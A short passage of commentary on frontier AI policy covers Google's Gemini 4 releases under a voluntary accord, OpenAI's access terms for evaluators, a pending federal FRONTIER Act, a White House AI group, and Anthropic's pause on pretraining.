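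Google has kept releasing models, including four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases don't break the accord Google signed, which has no terms on speed, but they show that a company that slows down without an agreement risks falling behind its competitors. OpenAI's terms for evaluators are closer to a broken promise, if Mowshowitz is right that they give less access than Altman pledged.

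A law could bind all of them, but Congress had not passed one by early December. Amodei wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules, which puts him closer to Lori Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act than to the original. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials he set up in October, should report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027. Anthropic plans to resume pretraining by then, unless Amodei decides its security and alignment work needs more time.
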